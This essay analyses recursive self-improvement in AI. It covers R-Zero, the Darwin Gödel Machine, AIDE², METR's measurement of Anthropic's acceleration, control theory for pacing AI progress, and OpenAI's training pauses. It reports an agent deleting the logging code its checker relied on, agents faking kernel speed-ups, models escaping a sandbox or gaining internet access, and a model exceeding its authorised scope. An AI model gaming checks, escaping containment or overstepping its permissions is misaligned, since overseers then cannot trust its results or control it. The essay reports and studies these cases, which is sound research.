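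In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that even a very small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent larger datasets from reducing the error in a regression model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a verifier, such as a person or a better model, to discard bad examples. Retraining then improved the estimate at first, but in the long run it drew the estimate towards the value implied by the verifier's judgments. Their theory predicts that the gains will level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

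### A model that sets and marks its own exercises

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows such a rise and fall in practice. The experiment starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, learns to write mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. Neither receives questions or answers from people.

The Solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that agree with this answer, the Challenger's reward is

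1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. The reward is 1 when half of the Solver's attempts agree and 0 when all of them do. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. From 8,000 questions, the program keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer. Then the next round begins with harder questions.

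The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model.

| Model size | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest of these models gained 5.5 points, then 0.4, then 0.6, and then lost 2.6. In a loop with a gain above one, each round would have added more than the last. Huang and colleagues found that larger models started to decline later, but still declined. They attribute the decline to an inherent instability or limitation in their method.

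VentureBeat reports that the share of correct labels, judged against a stronger model, also fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The training loop helps explain the decline. The Challenger is rewarded for finding questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, and the Solver's majority answer becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. If the right answer is 19 but the Solver answers 17 six times out of ten, training rewards 17, so the Solver's answers become more consistent but less accurate.

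The filter provides some negative feedback, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7, close to its untrained score of 26.3. Without the penalty for repetition, its mathematics score fell by more than three points, which fits Salvaggio's expectation that closed loops need a source of variety. But neither the filter nor the penalty can detect a wrong answer that the Solver gives most of the time.

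A related method, *Absolute Zero* (2025), avoids this problem by having the model set itself programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check by running code. Huang and colleagues still found that R-Zero scored between 1 and 3.5 points higher on mathematics for all four models they compared. Absolute Zero trained on code and R-Zero on mathematics, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison also covers only three rounds, before the 4-billion-parameter model declined sharply. Mostly correct answers can be good enough for a few rounds of training, especially if the questions suit the skill that the benchmark measures.

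### The Darwin Gödel Machine

R-Zero changes the exercises a model trains on but not how the model learns. Agents that rewrite their own code come closer to improving the system that makes the improvements. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with trial and selection.

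Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working descendants.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's failures on a coding benchmark and suggests a new feature.
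3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child agent.
4. The child takes the benchmark, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, in which agents try to fix real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part disabled.

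| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so only the latest agent modifies itself | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most useful test of recursive gain. A fixed improver achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The remaining 11 and 10 points suggest that the improved agents were also better improvers. A larger share of new agents could still edit code in the full system (51 per cent) than with the fixed improver (33 per cent), which also suggests this. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so if the fixed version varies about as much, chance probably doesn't explain the whole 10-point gap.

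Of these experiments on language models, Zhang and colleagues' provides the strongest evidence of recursive gain, but it does not show acceleration. They leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, during which the agent changed only its own code. The language models and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same.

The archive mattered even more than the changing improver. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A system that always chose the best agent as the parent reached only 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench.

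The improvements partly carried over to new conditions. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 14.2 for the starting agent. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot without any earlier exposure to it. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. But with either of two Claude models, the agent developed on Polyglot scored little more than one point above the starting agent on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise, but they support that claim only weakly.

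The system also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues openly state, that agents which do better on a coding benchmark will be better at improving themselves. An agent could score well and still have poor descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants, so the system evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do. This is closer than a benchmark score to what the test for recursive gain requires.

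### AIDE²

Weco, a start-up that makes AI research agents, released a system called AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the rewrite if the new version gets a higher grade.

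The inner agent sees a public score while it works, but its grade depends on private data it never sees. A rewrite that only exploits the public score should therefore not be kept. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

In an eight-day unattended run, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the outer agent accepted only two and four rewrites.

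Some of the changes were ordinary. The original agent put its entire history into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. The final agent also spread its attempts over five strategies instead of always refining its best result.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. But progress was uneven, since an agent from attempt 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four, including the weather task.

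Weco's commercial agent wrote all the changes in the main run and was never itself changed, so the run cannot show recursive gain, however high the grade rose. The accepted rewrites came at attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no trend toward shorter gaps. The run's structure resembles that of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison, which they call the ignition test. They let the agent from attempt 47 take over the outer loop and compared it with Weco's commercial agent. Both started from the same inner agent, and each made three runs of 50 attempts.

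| Agent in the outer loop | Average final grade | Attempts to get near the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from attempt 47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Weco's commercial agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The discovered agent may have been faster, but its final results were no better. The runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and Srikanth and colleagues don't claim that either agent is the better improver. A tie would still mean that an automatically developed agent could do the job of the strong agent Weco's engineers built, but not that the loop had begun to accelerate.

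*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that Weco claims only Level 1 on its own scale for this result, meaning that self-improvement is more cost-effective than human development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, which is the test for recursive gain. Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget. Other researchers have not yet reproduced the result sufficiently to confirm it.

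### Who controls the marks

Reward hacking occurs when a system improves its score without doing its task any better. The problem is older than language models. Huxiu describes EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to develop its own rules of thumb. One of its rules began adding its own name to the list of rules that had made a discovery, and its usefulness rating rose almost to the maximum.

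Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had not run. Their program logged a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool, and the checker counted an invented result if the model then copied such a marker into its ordinary text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the code that logged the markers. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent did reduce the invented results but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a loop that selected only on the score would have ranked the agent that cheated higher.

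Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking functions from the agent reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In AIDE², reward hacking fell during the run even though the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up kernels, then checked whether the gains survived when the kernels ran inside real training programs. The starting agent produced false gains in 55 per cent of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32 per cent. Weco's commercial agent did so in 39 per cent, only three more cases than the final agent.

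The final AIDE² agent also patched a scoring script that had marked every test in a task as failed whenever one did. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, and it probably was one. But such a repair can raise the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, so results on separate benchmarks are better evidence of its skill.

Even an honest and fairly accurate checker becomes less useful as good ideas get scarcer. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of real improvements and 10 per cent of bad changes. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, it accepts 180 of them and 80 bad changes. If only 50 are real improvements, it accepts 45 of them and 95 bad changes, so most of what it accepts is harmful or useless. In a loop, these mistakes affect later changes because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false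 acceptance can derail the rest of a search.

Learning can also stall when the checker is reliable. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-editing agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have proposed a method to get past this limit. R-Zero shows why making the test harder is not enough, since its answers became less reliable as its questions became more difficult. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also trains one model to set harder questions as another improves, but both models rely on an external search environment, so some of the evidence for the answers still comes from outside them.

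## How strong the loop is in AI research today

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are small loops, in which an agent edits its own code. A laboratory's loop also includes its researchers, its computing power and the months it takes to train a model, so its strength could be quite different. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues applied their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to the available data, and the result was below the threshold. Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had a year before.

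The two findings are compatible, because a loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. They are not entirely independent, since the first finding's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR.

### A first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues leave out the slower loop through revenue and rewrite the rest of their condition as three factors so that they can compare it with data. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is above one.

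They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

| Factor | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return on research | 1 | Efficiency tripled each year in a 2024 estimate, while staff and AI chips also grew roughly threefold a year |
| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | about 9% | Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain, spread over 16 points |
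| ECI points gained from better algorithms | 6.5 | The slope of ECI against the logarithm of computing power, across many models |

The 6.5 means doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds as much.

They had almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, so they first worked out how large it would have to be for the product of the three factors to reach one. Given the other two values, each ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

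The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent per point, which gives

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

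Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. ECI rises by 4.5 points, and research becomes about 47 per cent more productive. With a return of 1, that eventually makes algorithms a further 47 per cent more efficient. The next trip round the loop adds 24 per cent and each later one adds less, so the feedback is positive but fades.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very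 unlikely.

The figure also describes engineers' own tasks, whereas the formula uses the effect on research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research inputs, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

The table shows how the product changes with the total gain in research productivity over the 16 points. The last column assumes that the efficiency of algorithms grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collected, and that research effort still triples.

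| Gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If tenfold growth raises the return on research from 1 to 2.1 and nothing else changes, the product becomes 2.1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 1.2, which puts the loop above the threshold. The gain per ECI point needed to reach the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent.

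But research effort has probably been growing faster as well. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of research spending and that part grows a hundredfold in a year while everything else triples, total effort grows about 4.3-fold and the product falls from 1.2 to 0.93. So a plausible change in a number that no laboratory has published is enough to move the estimate back across the threshold.

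Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If AI did not raise research productivity over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those eight would have raised it by about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold even with a return of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over the whole period but could become so soon.

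Ramez Naam estimated in 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion, whereas the calculation above implies a factor of only about 1.7. In the terms used by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam's estimate corresponds to a product of between 0.1 and 0.2, as in the first two rows of the table. Those rows assume that AI has made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, so most of the difference could lie in how much AI helps research. Cunningham and colleagues used a figure for this that they thought too high, to show that even then the loop would be below the threshold. If a fourfold gain in engineers' work multiplied total research effort by only 1.6, their calculation would give a factor close to five, the low end of Naam's range.

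### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to estimate a laboratory's progress from the models it releases. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. According to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw data on the efficiency of algorithms, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

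Using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

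The estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate.

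Other choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 would be too low for Anthropic.

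### Why computing power is not the explanation

Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have scored so well because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. In that case, progress could have returned to a slower pace with later models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but a steady increase produces steady progress, so it does not explain why progress sped up. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

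METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considered this number very uncertain. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times.

If growth in training compute did not speed up, something else must have sped up a great deal. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, computing power and algorithmic efficiency contribute equally to ECI. Suppose that training compute keeps growing at its long-run rate of four to five times a year, and that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. For ECI to rise 1.9 times as fast as before, efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year, three times the highest estimate they found. With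 METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, efficiency would have to grow eight- or ninefold a year, which is much closer to published estimates.

Either Anthropic's algorithms improved extraordinarily fast, or part of the rise in AECI has another source. METR said its figure might be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave reasons the figure might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

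### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is missing. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

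Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that describing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a plan for going faster, and also cited commercial reasons. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

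METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. These arrangements make deliberate bias less likely, but they can't replace the missing data. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

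METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Because Anthropic removed the details, outsiders can't tell how close any of these limits might be.

Even so, the assessment changed some forecasts. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

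### What the laboratories count

The companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Most of these measures count the work that AI does, which can grow much faster than research itself.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because code can grow longer without getting better. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it will soon level off whatever happens to the pace of research.

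Even so, eight times as much code may be evidence of higher productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that researchers at Anthropic had become more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his condition is hard to meet. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half the day coding and becomes eight times as fast at it finishes the whole day's work only 1.8 times as fast.

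In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can score this task, and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have already spent years working on a laboratory's real training code, so the same model would probably speed it up far less.

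Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure responsibility instead of output, by estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which the index approaches full automation by the end of 2027. Such a forecast is weak evidence about the threshold, because a fully automated laboratory can still have a return on research below one.

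In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

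| Measure | Value | How it can rise without faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the earlier level | Code becomes longer or less useful |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | over 80% | People spend the time they save on checking it |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% | Claude leads the easier projects, and the hard ones still set the pace |
| OpenAI's research intern | announced | It completes tasks that contribute little to the next model |

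Surveys have the opposite weakness, since they cover research directly but depend on people's impressions. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. Under the formula, a twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points would bring the loop to the threshold. But these employees' gain would be spread over more points because they were using a newer model, and total research effort would have risen much less than twelvefold.

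METR (2026) found smaller effects in a survey of technical workers. The median respondent thought that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by just 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference probably comes from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick.

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate these figures. Tom's Hardware points out that the June figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic had filed to go public. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to be building its successor models automatically. But Anthropic has also committed to stronger security and closer monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.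 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### Giving agents a whole research question

Another way to find out what AI contributes is a shadow evaluation, in which AI agents attempt research that people have done but not yet published. The agents can't have learned the answer in training, and the people who know the problem best can judge the results.

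In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

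Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the cases suggest that AI could write nearly all the code while the research still depended on people. Anthropic staff similarly described AI to METR mainly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

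In Burtsev's terms, such rejections lower the operational closure, however autonomous the agents are.

### Why a doubled pace is not enough

Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year is a threshold of speed. A laboratory can cross it with a loop that is much too weak to sustain its own acceleration. The August report placed Anthropic's models below the speed threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

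Suppose that AI gave no help with research before October 2025, and call the pace of progress at that time 1. From then on, each cycle's pace is 1 plus g times the previous cycle's pace. With g = 0.5, the pace levels off at 2, so the laboratory eventually makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two.

The next table uses METR's figures to calculate what g would have to be for different numbers of completed cycles. Burtsev's half-year cycle would allow two cycles since October 2025.

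| Pace compared with before | g after one cycle | g after two cycles | g after many cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

METR's central estimate implies a gain below one in every column. The two-cycle figure of 0.57 is close to the 0.6 from the calibration, but both are so uncertain that the agreement is partly luck. If other causes produced a fifth of the acceleration, the gain would be about 0.5. At the top of METR's range the gain could be one or more, and at the bottom it would be only slightly higher than Naam's estimate implies.

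This calculation is crude because it treats the gain g as constant, when it is probably rising as models improve, and ignores any help that AI gave before October 2025. Still, it shows what a repeat of METR's measurement could reveal. If g stays at 0.57, the pace will rise from 1.9 to about 2.2 after two more cycles and level off at about 2.3. If g has risen to 1.1, the pace will reach about 4.4 after the same two cycles.

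A laboratory could also produce such a rise by doubling its spending, so the measurement has to account for outside inputs. The most useful series would show how fast the efficiency of algorithms is growing, alongside the growth in staff, computing power for experiments and spending on AI researchers. If efficiency grew faster each year while outside inputs stayed constant, the loop would be sustaining its own acceleration.

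The other important series is the gain in research productivity per ECI point, measured separately for each new model. A laboratory could estimate it by randomly giving some research teams the new model and others the old one, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend such a trial. If successive models raised productivity by 5, 8 and 12 per cent per point, the loop would be getting stronger and, with a return on research of 1, approaching the threshold of 15 per cent.

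Some of these numbers already exist. METR saw evidence at Anthropic that it could not describe in public, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

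## Using negative feedback to regulate a self-amplifying process

A regulator needs a target, a measurement, a comparison between the two, and a means of acting on the difference, so measuring a loop is not enough to control it. An accurate thermostat, for example, cannot warm a room if it isn't connected to the furnace. When METR assessed Anthropic, it similarly measured the pace of progress but had no agreed limit to compare it with and no power to change it.

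A regulator with all four parts can still act too late. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener accepted that people can perhaps come to understand any machine they build, but warned that they may need much longer to do so than the machine needs to act. People can criticise what a machine does, he wrote, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees and brakes, but only after the car has hit a wall. A self-improving AI would also get faster between one check and the next.

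A regulator can also have too few ways to respond. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) calls the number of distinguishable states of a system its variety, and states a law of requisite variety: only variety in the regulator's responses can reduce variety in the results. Suppose that capability would grow by 4, 8, 12 or 16 per cent a year if left alone, and the target is 4. A regulator that can subtract 0, 4, 8 or 12 points can always reach the target. If it can subtract only 0 or 8, it can reduce 12 to 4 and 16 to 8, but it can't reduce 8 to 4, so growth will be either 4 or 8 per cent. No other pair of responses would leave fewer than two possible rates, because four initial rates divided by two responses is two.

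The law assumes that one response never turns two disturbances into the same result. A complete pause breaks this assumption because it reduces every growth rate to zero. This makes a pause attractive to a regulator that understands little about what is going wrong, but zero may not be the desired growth rate.

### How much delay a regulator can afford

Let x be the amount by which capability exceeds some permitted path. Left alone, the excess grows at the rate a. The regulator pushes it down with strength k, but its information is out of date by a time τ:

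rate of change of x(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − τ).

If k is no larger than a, the correction is too weak and the excess keeps growing. If k is too large, the regulator overcorrects and x swings more and more widely. On the border between shrinking and growing swings, x swings by a constant amount. Let θ be the angle through which this swing turns during the delay, where a full circle is one complete swing. The equation then holds only if

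a = k cos θ and θ/τ = k sin θ.

Dividing the second condition by the first gives

tan θ/θ = 1/(aτ).

For angles between zero and a quarter turn, tan θ is larger than θ, so a solution exists only if aτ is below 1. As aτ approaches 1, the strongest safe correction falls towards a, the weakest useful one. At aτ = 1 the two are equal, and no value of k works. N. D. Hayes proved the complete result in the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* in 1950, and it is now standard in the control of systems with delays.

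For example, if the excess doubles every four months, then a is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per month, and the delay must stay below 1/0.173, or about 5.8 months.

| Delay | Monthly correction that works, as a share of the old reading |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% to 146% |
| 3 months | 17% to 42% |
| 5 months | 17% to 21% |
| 5.5 months | 17.3% to 18.6% |
| 6 months | none |

Delays well short of 5.8 months are already hard to manage, because nobody could set the strength of an AI policy to within a percentage point. A regulator that also reacts to how fast the excess is changing can tolerate up to twice the delay, and one with a perfect forecast could tolerate more, but forecasts of AI progress are far from perfect.

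A real regulator also has a maximum strength. The control engineer Gunter Stein warned in *Respect the Unstable* (2003) that feedback can stabilize an unstable system only within a limited range. If the regulator in the example could remove at most 10 points a month, an excess of more than 58 points would keep growing.

The four-month figure may be too pessimistic, because an excess can grow more slowly than capability itself. In Burtsev's model, a lead grows at most at the rate ln R divided by the cycle time, so the regulator's delay would have to be shorter than

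cycle time/ln R.

With a half-year cycle and an R of 1.2, this gives at least 2.7 years. With an R of 2, it gives about nine months, and if the cycle then shrank to one month, only six weeks. A regulator that is fast enough today could therefore become too slow if R rises or the cycle shortens.

METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and publication took another week, so measurement alone can take three months. Legislation is even slower. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "passing laws can take time" while AI advances very quickly. A legislature could hardly pass a new law after every deviation, so it would have to set limits in advance and give somebody the power to enforce them quickly.

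### What OpenAI's pauses controlled

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026 after models got out of the environments meant to contain them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software. OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

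The September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

These pauses had a target (no model gets out), a measurement (incidents that staff noticed) and an action that bound the company while it lasted. But the target was containment, and nobody had set one for the speed of improvement. The pauses worked like a fuse, which does nothing until a fault occurs and then cuts the current completely. If capability was doubling every four months and all progress stopped for 11 days, capability ended up about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and then grew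 as fast as before. The ban on internet access may matter more, because it outlasted the pause.

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This case also had a standard, a test and an action, but the action restricted customers' access. Withholding a model reduces revenue, which weakens the slower feedback loop in which revenue pays for computing power. It does not by itself stop the company from using the model in research on its successor.

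### Proposals to regulate the pace

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
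- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

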